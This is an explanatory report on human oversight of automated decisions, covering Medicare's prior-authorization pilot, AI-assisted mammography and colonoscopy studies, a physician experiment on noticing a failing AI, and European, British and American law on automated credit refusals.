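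The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in *JAMA* in October. Researchers compared the use of targeted services in the six states with use elsewhere, before and after the launch. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, steroid injections fell by 15% and other targeted services by about 20%. The use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests that prior authorization caused the drop.

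The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned how to get requests approved, or some patients may have received injections in May that they should have had in March. The drop in other services shrank less, from 21% to 18%. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) quotes the lead author, Hannah Neprash, as saying that it is not yet possible to tell from the study whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

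The fall in use probably includes requests that doctors never made because they expected a refusal or had no time for the paperwork. The rule on clinician review does not help those patients, because no request was denied. The savings may also be modest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes, used to treat wounds, made up the vast majority of spending on the targeted services, and that rising prices largely drove the growth.

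Congress could still end the WISeR pilot. In June a House committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for it, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December.

### What appeals reveal about the first review

Critics of insurers often cite the share of denials overturned on appeal. Becker's reports in *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* that lawmakers cited a 2018 federal audit of Medicare Advantage in which 75% of denied requests "were overturned on appeal". That figure almost certainly covers only the denials that someone appealed.

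Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of those denials, and 75 appeals succeed. The reversal rate on appeal is 75%, but the insurer has reversed only 7.5% of its denials. The first reviewers were wrong at most 75 times if the 900 unappealed denials were all correct, and up to 975 times if those were all wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow this range, because patients with strong cases or determined doctors are more likely to appeal.

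Even a successful appeal may not mean the first review was careless. The patient's doctor may have added a scan that the first reviewer never saw, or the second reviewer may have been more lenient. A low appeal rate does not mean that patients accept the decisions, since few people will spend hours contesting a denied blood test. Insurers can therefore deny small claims quickly, at little cost and with little chance of being challenged.

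The same caution applies to Cigna. After the PxDx report, the congressional committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to the company about a group of prior-authorization denials, about 80% of which were overturned, according to ProPublica. She argued that if those figures were typical of Cigna's commercial plans, PxDx was leading customers to pay for care that their insurance should cover. But PxDx reviewed bills for care already given, and people may appeal those denials at a very different rate.

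WISeR's appeal figures may be even less informative. A doctor cannot appeal a refused request directly. The patient must first have the treatment, after a warning that Medicare may not pay. Medicare then denies the claim, and only then can the patient or doctor appeal. The figures therefore leave out patients who cannot risk the bill. Counting successful resubmissions would be more useful, though some only correct paperwork.

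Independent clinicians could test the first review by judging a random sample of requests without knowing the company's decision. If they checked 300 refusals and found 10% wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 7% and 13%. At ten minutes each, this would take 50 hours. The sample should also include approvals, because nobody appeals a wrong approval. CMS's audits may already do something similar, but House Democrats complained that the agency had not released comprehensive data and asked when it would share the results of its first audit. In June, a letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) requested figures on approvals, refusals, waiting times and appeals. If the figures also included the time clinicians spent on each refusal, they would show whether any of the companies was working at Cigna's pace.

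## Breast-cancer screening with one radiologist instead of two

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few show any sign of cancer. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI picked out the scans that needed only one radiologist, and this approach found more cancers than standard double reading, with 44% fewer readings. This is good evidence for dropping some second readings, but the trial did not test whether the remaining radiologist would notice if the AI got worse.

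### Why two people read each scan

A small tumour on a mammogram can look much like normal dense tissue. European guidelines therefore recommend **double reading**, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. If a scan is hard to judge, two radiologists discuss it at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The second reading finds few extra cancers for the time it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about 2,300 second readings for each extra cancer, or about 45 hours of work at 50 scans an hour.

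Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. But in Skåne, the Swedish region where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision.

Two readers still miss some tumours. An **interval cancer** is one that screening missed and doctors diagnose before the next round. In 20% to 30% of interval cancers, researchers who look back at the earlier mammograms find highly suspicious signs. The rest may have grown quickly or been invisible on the scan.

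### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it.

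Lång and colleagues published the results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists | AI marks on the scan | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 259 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 181 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 416 | 208 |

(Another 306 scans got no score because the software failed, and they went through ordinary double reading.)

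The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. They read the images without the AI's marks, then turned the marks on to check for anything they had overlooked. For the 1% of scans with the highest risk scores, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the AI was obviously wrong.

A radiologist always decided whether to recall a woman, so every case still had a human in the loop. On Liu and Liu's scale, the AI's marks are advice (A1). But the AI also decided which scans would get a second reader, and nobody approved those decisions one by one, which is closer to A3.

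Radiologists often overruled the AI, recalling only about 39% of the women it rated in the riskiest 1%. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have led to nearly seven times as many recalls in that group.

### More cancers from fewer readings

Two later papers cover the whole trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers, the trial's main outcome.

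| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, though the true increase could plausibly be from 9% to 51%. It recalled 83 more women, and additional cancers account for 76 of those extra recalls.

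The interval-cancer result is less decisive. The researchers had agreed in advance to treat the AI method as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method met that standard. But because the range includes an increase, the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) states that AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction", but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, correctly describes the reduction as non-significant.

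The interval rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The AI method found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group by the end of follow-up.

The next screening round would probably have found the cancer in some of those 65 women, so the AI brought their diagnosis forward. Others may have had a tumour that would never have harmed them. Finding such a tumour is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery. It also makes screening look more sensitive, because harmless tumours are counted as detected cancers.

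Hernström and colleagues report some reassuring results, with 58 more small invasive cancers in the AI group, which are easier to treat than large ones, and no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. However, more than half of the extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade (100 in the AI group against 67 in the control group). The next screening round should help show whether the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward. If it did, fewer cancers should turn up among the women in the AI group.

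### What the trial supports

The MASAI trial supports dropping the second reader for scans with low AI scores when the remaining reader is experienced and has the AI's help. The trial changed the number of readers and the help they received at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. Radiologists probably found the extra cancers because of the AI's scores and marks, not because there were fewer readers. A hospital that used the AI only to decide which scans to read once, without showing radiologists the marks, could not expect the same result.

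The trial did not test removing the remaining radiologist, though its figures make the idea tempting. In the first analysis, radiologists read 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one for every 100 hours of reading. They also recalled 253 women who turned out to be healthy. If nobody had read those scans, screening would have found 238 cancers instead of 244. Some women in this group may have reported a lump at their appointment, information that was not in the images available to the AI.

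Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, is more relevant to removing both readers. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98, plausible range 0.93 to 1.04). But AI worked alone only in the first reading, and two radiologists still discussed the scans it flagged before any woman was recalled.

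MASAI's results may not apply to every hospital. One centre in Malmö did all the reading, using one make of X-ray machine and one version of one AI system. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only radiologists with more than two could read scans alone. Less experienced readers tend to recall more healthy women, and the trial can't show how they would perform without a second reader. Sweden also recalls only about 2% of women, fewer than many other countries.

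### How many radiologists it saves

The AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings. The researchers did not measure how long readings took, but Lång and colleagues assumed 50 an hour. At that rate, the AI group needed about 970 fewer hours of reading over the 20 months of the trial. One radiologist would take six months to work that many hours on the schedule their paper implies, or nearly nine months on the schedule assumed earlier for reviewers.

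If the centre had used the AI for all the women in the trial, it would have saved about 1,950 hours. This is less than one full-time post, at a centre where 16 radiologists shared the reading. Cutting readings by 44% would therefore reduce the need for radiologists by much less than 44%, since they also assess recalled women, perform biopsies and attend meetings about treatment.

The full saving also depends on a reading taking no longer with AI than without it. Radiologists may take more care when they know no colleague will look at the scan, and checking the AI's marks also takes time. At 50 readings an hour, each one takes 72 seconds. Adding 20 seconds to every reading in the AI group would use up 340 of the 970 hours.

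A national programme would save more time. About 2.1 million women a year attend breast screening in the UK, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report on a new British trial. Reading their scans as in MASAI would save about 39,000 hours a year, the work of 29 full-time readers. However, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that the British trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

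The British trial, EDITH, began recruiting in November 2026 and will eventually run at 30 sites. At least one radiologist will read each scan, and the health service will change its practice only if the AI method proves as safe and effective as the current one. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, so a national change in staffing based on its results is unlikely before about 2030. Ireland's health service is at an earlier stage and was still "exploring" AI in October, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

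Other programmes have moved faster, and Hernström and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that some were already introducing AI. The European position paper cites a non-randomised study in which reading work fell by 34% while detection rose by 17%. None of these sources reports that a programme has cut radiologists' jobs. Where radiologists are scarce, a programme is more likely to use the saved hours to shorten waits than to cut jobs. Gommers argues this in AJMC's *Change is Coming*, saying that radiologists could focus on other clinical tasks.

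Single reading could also make it harder to train new radiologists. Under double reading, a beginner can read any scan because a colleague reads it too. Under MASAI's rules, a beginner could read only the roughly 7% of scans that still had two readers, and these contain far more cancers than usual. To train beginners on ordinary scans, a programme would need to have some of them read twice, and so give up part of the saving.

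### If the AI gets worse

An AI can become less accurate when a hospital changes its X-ray machines, the supplier updates the software, or the women screened differ from those in the training data. In screening, the most dangerous result would be that the AI starts giving lower scores to scans that show cancer.

If 85 of every 100 detectable cancers normally score 10, as in MASAI's first analysis, a fault that halves that number sends about 42 more cancers to a single reader. If they score 7 or below, the reader also gets no marks from the AI. Worse, she knows the AI has rated the scan low-risk, and about one in 5,000 such scans has a detected cancer.

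Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly because they expected that a radiologist who knew the AI had scored a scan as low-risk would recall fewer healthy women. This is useful when the score is right, but when a low score is wrong, the radiologist is less likely to look hard for the tumour the AI missed.

In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, very experienced radiologists judged 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, which suggests how strongly the AI can influence their judgment.

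A lone reader would also struggle to notice the decline from her own results. If she reads 5,000 scans a year, she should find about 32 cancers at MASAI's rate. If the AI's decline made her miss a quarter of them, she would find 24, but a count that low could easily occur by chance. She would learn about false alarms within weeks, from the tests on women she recalled, but a missed cancer might take two years to appear.

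The programme can see more by pooling its data. It could track what share of scans score 10 and what share of cancers come from that group. Even a good update can change these figures. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rules, more of those cancers would get two readers, but an update that lowered the share would have the opposite effect. (Hospitals' legal duties to monitor AI are a separate matter.)

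### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

In a German experiment, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether people notice an AI getting worse (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help, and told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

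The AI's accuracy then fell across four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline.

The physicians did not follow the AI blindly, since always agreeing with it in the last block would have scored zero. But they still agreed with it too often, and their accuracy was little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the first block, they overruled the AI often enough to score below its 90% accuracy.

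Half of the physicians had to judge each recording before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called **cognitive forcing** that is meant to make people think for themselves. It did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, physicians who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The physicians' first answers help explain why. These answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so the physicians could still judge the sounds, but they changed some correct answers to match the AI. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so every switch to its answer was a mistake. The physicians' confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they blamed themselves for the disagreements.

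The experiment was artificial in several ways:

- Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience did not affect the results.
- They had no patient to examine and no other test results to consult.
- Half of the recordings were abnormal, whereas cancer is rare in screening.
- The AI collapsed within 40 cases, and the accuracy always fell in the same order.
- In the last block, the picture of each heart sound came from a different recording, so the researchers can't be sure how much of the result was due to the AI's wrong answers.

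A clinician with a patient in front of her might do better. But a real fault may be smaller and come and go, and so be harder to notice, and a busy clinic adds fatigue and time pressure. The result also fits the earlier simulation in which physicians missed most of the errors in drafted messages.

Having physicians judge each case before they see the AI's answer could still help monitor the AI. Suppose physicians working alone are right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Their first answers would match a 90%-accurate AI's in 70% of cases, but would match an always-wrong AI's in only 25% of cases. Software that compared the two sets of answers could flag the failure even if no physician noticed it. MASAI's procedure was less suited to this because radiologists saw the risk score before they looked at the scan.

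Another option is to plant known errors, as discussed earlier for call centres. Neely (2026) recommends this in *A human in the loop is not a control* for any company that relies on human oversight. Screening needs such a test more than most services, because a radiologist who reads 5,000 low-risk scans a year may see only one detectable cancer. A programme could add 100 old scans with known cancers and deliberately give them low scores, which would increase her reading by 2%. If she caught 80 of them, her true detection rate on such scans would probably be between 71% and 87%. The test may still overestimate her usual detection rate, because readers who keep finding cancers among low-risk scans will start to look more carefully.

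### Do doctors lose the skill?

A second reader or a backup plan is useful only if people can still do the work without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors keep this ability in camera examinations of the bowel. They point out that working with AI could train doctors or erode their skills.

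The researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. ICT&health's *AI “assistance” during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills* reports that they analysed 1,443 colonoscopies performed between September 2021 and March 2022. Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations they did without AI was 22.4%, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025). If the two periods had similar numbers of patients, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.5 and 10.5 percentage points.

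The study compared different patients at different times, so it does not establish that doctors lost skill, though many people have read it that way. If the patients who came in winter had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors were as good as ever. The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had the AI, they randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without it. This makes it unlikely that doctors saved the AI for patients with more adenomas, but it does not make these patients comparable with those examined before the AI arrived.

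The results with AI could reflect either a decline in doctors' skills or fewer adenomas among later patients. *Relying on AI in Colonoscopies May Erode Clinicians' Skills* (2025) reports that detection with AI was not significantly higher than detection before AI was introduced. The doctors may have got worse and the AI made up for it. But if later patients had fewer adenomas, so that unaided doctors found them in 22.4% of patients, an AI that raised detection by a fifth would bring the rate to about 27%, close to the original 28.4%.

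The researchers were surprised that detection fell more at centres that had started with higher rates, and took this as a sign that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually high detection rate in autumn will tend to have a lower one in the following months, whether or not it uses AI.

Even if AI did change how the doctors worked, a few months seems a short time for experienced people to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive after getting used to a machine that points things out, and regular practice without AI might reverse that. A better study would follow centres without AI over the same months, or test the same doctors on the same recordings before and after.

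MASAI gives a little evidence from screening on whether radiologists who use AI get worse at reading without it. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI, so the same people kept reading both ways. In the control group, they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the first analysis and 5.0 over the whole trial, which gives no clear sign that their unaided reading got worse. But they kept practising without AI during the trial, and radiologists in a programme that used AI for every scan would lose that practice unless the programme set aside some of the saved hours for it.

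## Credit scoring and human involvement under European law

European data-protection law prohibits software, in principle, from refusing a loan without human involvement, though its exceptions may cover some online lending. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that a credit score can itself count as the decision, so the prohibition may apply even if a bank employee signs the refusal. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. In a European Commission experiment with 1,411 professionals, people advised by a discriminatory AI made discriminatory choices, although they knew what it favoured and could overrule it.

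### From application to refusal

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, describe how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. An application usually goes through these steps:

1. The customer applies online or at a branch, where a front-desk adviser can help fill in the form.
2. The bank combines its own data, such as income and past transactions, with a score from a credit agency, usually SCHUFA.
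3. Software applies the bank's rules and shows a green, yellow or red light.
4. The adviser generally approves a green application and rejects a red one.
5. If the light is yellow, the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely independently.

Bank employees can also depart from the recommendation or bypass the software. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would easily cover those ten months, but the rating system had no way to record this and treated him as having no income.

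This case shows a weakness in relying on the yellow light. The software escalates applications when its own result is unclear, but a man with no recorded income may get a clear red. Someone who knows about his severance payment then has to step in. The applicant might mention it to an adviser at a branch, but he can't on an online form without a free-text field.

Employees' discretion can also hurt applicants. Another adviser complained that the credit department sometimes turned down a sound business because an earlier customer in the same industry had defaulted. Bonuses can also affect decisions, since an employee rewarded for the volume of loans has a reason to overrule red lights, while one judged on defaults has a reason to overrule green ones. Züger and colleagues did not count how often employees overruled the lights in either direction.

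### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The CJEU treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so a lender can break the law even if no applicant complains. There are three exceptions:

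- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A person then gets involved only after a refusal, and only if the applicant asks. On Liu and Liu's scale, this is closer to A3 (bounded delegated action) than to a rule that a person must approve each decision.

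Under guidelines that European data-protection regulators finalised in 2018, lenders cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA sells banks scores that predict whether a person will repay. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to remove entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

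The Court disagreed, ruling that producing the score is already an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court's main concern was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculated it. For the same reason, a bank employee may have the authority to approve the loan but no means of checking whether the score is right.

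A bank employee's signature doesn't settle the matter, because the agency has already made an automated decision by the time she signs. Nothing she does at the bank puts a person into that earlier step. Her involvement matters only if it changes how much the bank relies on the score.

Züger and colleagues read the judgment more broadly, to mean that a process remains automated if a person merely accepts the software's recommendation. This is a sensible reading of Article 22 and matches the authorities' guidelines, but the Court ruled on the agency's score, not on the work of bank employees. The ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score, as noted on the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023).

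The result could therefore differ between banks. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with low scores. The first refuses 980, and the second, whose analysts examine each file, refuses 700. The first bank looks much like the one in the judgment, while the second could argue that its analysts make the decisions, not the score. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

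Diligent analysts will usually agree with an accurate score, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that their review was careless. To tell careful review from careless review, a regulator would need to know what the analysts read, how long they spent on each file and what happened when they disagreed with the score. Records of this would be better evidence than the assurances of the bankers Züger and colleagues interviewed, who insisted that people make the decisions.

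Under the judgment, an agency can still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions applies. The German court seriously doubted whether German law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

### An explanation the applicant can use

In a second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an analysis of the case, her credit score was in fact good.

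In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what such a customer is entitled to know. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Providing only the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

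For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she failed because of three missed payments in 2024, and that she would have passed with only one missed payment. If two of those payments belong to someone with a similar name, she knows what to contest, and the employee who reviews her complaint knows what to check. A letter that mentions only "insufficient creditworthiness" would not give either of them this information.

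The ruling also limits the trade-secret defence SCHUFA used against OQ. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets must show them to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure.

Borrowers have also gained a more specific right. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, lets them ask for human intervention whenever a lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. They can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review. For ordinary consumer loans, this largely avoids the argument over whether the lender's employee did enough for the decision to escape Article 22. (The right to reach a person when buying financial services at a distance, discussed in connection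 with Klarna, is separate.)

### A proposal to loosen the rule

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package on data rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

In April, the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, circulated a compromise that kept the prohibition. But the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. On a strict reading of current law, a bank with enough analysts to review every application might find it hard to argue that automatic refusals are necessary. Under the compromise wording, it could refuse applications automatically and have analysts review them only when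 customers object.

Governments agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, after which negotiations can begin. Until the negotiations finish, the current Article 22 and both CJEU rulings apply.

### What the AI Act will add

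The EU's AI Act regulates the review itself more closely. It classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can do five things.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in lending |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Know that the form cannot record a severance payment |
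| Stay aware of automation bias | Look at the applicant's bank statements before accepting a red light |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 90 means a 90% chance of repayment or a rank |
| Disregard or reverse the output | Approve a loan despite a red light |
| Stop the system safely | Suspend automatic refusals after a faulty update |

Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act sets no minimum time for a review, so any requirement to allow enough time would have to come from the duty to provide support. On automation bias, the Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it, and the studies of physicians suggest that awareness may not help much.

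These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved simplification measures in June, and the resulting amendment postponed the duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants must rely on the GDPR and consumer-credit law.

The AI Act may not cover some lending software, because it is not meant to apply to systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The banks' managers said the recommendation systems that Züger and colleagues studied were of this kind, although front-desk employees called them "AI". Refusal by simple rules can affect an applicant just as badly as refusal by a machine-learning model. Article 22 of the GDPR covers both, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

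### Do overseers correct a discriminatory AI?

One purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. *Better together*, a scholarly article on the Act, describes correcting AI bias as one of the main links between human oversight and fairness. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct such bias.

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate work. To simulate borrowing, they received 100 units of experimental money (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay.

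The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

705 banking professionals and 706 human-resources professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly assigned 460 participants to work without AI, 474 to use the fair AI and 477 to use the generic one. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose performed well or paid back more. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed everyone using an AI how much weight it gave each characteristic.

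The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Their choices between men and women changed with the AI they used:

| Help | Effect of gender on their choices |
|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women |
| Fair AI | No clear preference |
| Generic AI | Favoured men |

The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, and the generic AI led to discrimination against Italians. Participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country, and these preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

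Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as **algorithm aversion**, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

A weak influence can still cause discrimination if it always favours the same group. Suppose lenders choose between a man and an equally creditworthy woman 1,000 times, and would pick the man half the time without AI. If an AI that always favours men changes 5% of the choices from the woman to the man, men get 550 loans and women 450. Each lender may have overruled the AI many times and feel independent of it.

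The experiment differed from real lending. The sums were tiny, no homes or businesses were at stake, and participants chose between two people instead of approving or refusing one. They had no bank statements and got no feedback on their decisions. The finding that most of them would have earned more by always following the AI deserves caution, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and did not test them on a separate group.

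However, the experiment made oversight easier than it would be at a bank in one important respect, because participants knew that the generic AI used gender and nationality. A bank's model is more likely to use something correlated with gender, such as a career break or part-time work, and the person reviewing its advice may not have been warned.

Participants had much of what Article 14 requires. They knew the AI's main limitation, could see how it reached its ratings and were free to reject them. Follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers showed that they wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI, and that they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Training on the software alone would not change that. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, therefore argues for going beyond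 human checks of individual AI suggestions.

A reviewer can rarely see discrimination in one file. Suppose a bank refuses 25% of women and 20% of similar men. The bank would need about 1,100 applications from each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically. A reviewer who reads 20 files a day would need half a working year to see that many and would have to keep a tally, while a large bank could pool them within days. The bank should compare results for women and men in both the AI's recommendations and the final decisions, since employees can add their own bias or remove the AI's.

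### Britain's test and America's reasons

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The rules took effect in February 2026, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

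The test makes a token human sign-off harder to defend, but the new law also reduces lenders' need for one, because they can generally make significant decisions automatically unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must still tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts, so it is less certain in Britain that a credit agency's score counts as a decision in its own right.

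US federal law, by contrast, allows a lender to refuse credit with no human involvement, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to specific reasons. The lender must normally notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either state the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

| | EU | UK | US |
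|---|---|---|---|
| Can a lender refuse with no person involved? | Only under an exception | Usually | Yes |
| Can the applicant ask for a person to review it? | Yes | Yes | Not under federal credit law |
| What must the lender or agency explain? | How it used her data | Information about the decision | The main reasons for refusal |

A practical advantage of the US rule is that a refused applicant learns she is entitled to reasons without having to show that the decision was automated. If the reason is a debt she has already repaid, she can dispute the entry with the credit agency. But reasons help less when the data are accurate and the conclusion is wrong. The man with the severance payment could receive a truthful letter giving "insufficient income" as the reason, and nobody at the lender would have to consider his explanation.

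US and EU law also treat credit agencies very differently. When a US lender refuses someone because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision. SCHUFA made the same argument before the EU Court of Justice and lost. Some American card issuers reconsider applications if the customer phones, but neither US law requires this.

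### What outsiders can learn about refusals

A refused applicant can learn something about her own case under all three systems. To judge whether human review works, outsiders would also need totals, such as how many refusals a lender's employees examined and how many they changed. The GDPR does not require lenders to publish these figures. The research by Züger and colleagues gives a good idea of which employees can change a decision in Germany, but it does not include a reversal rate.

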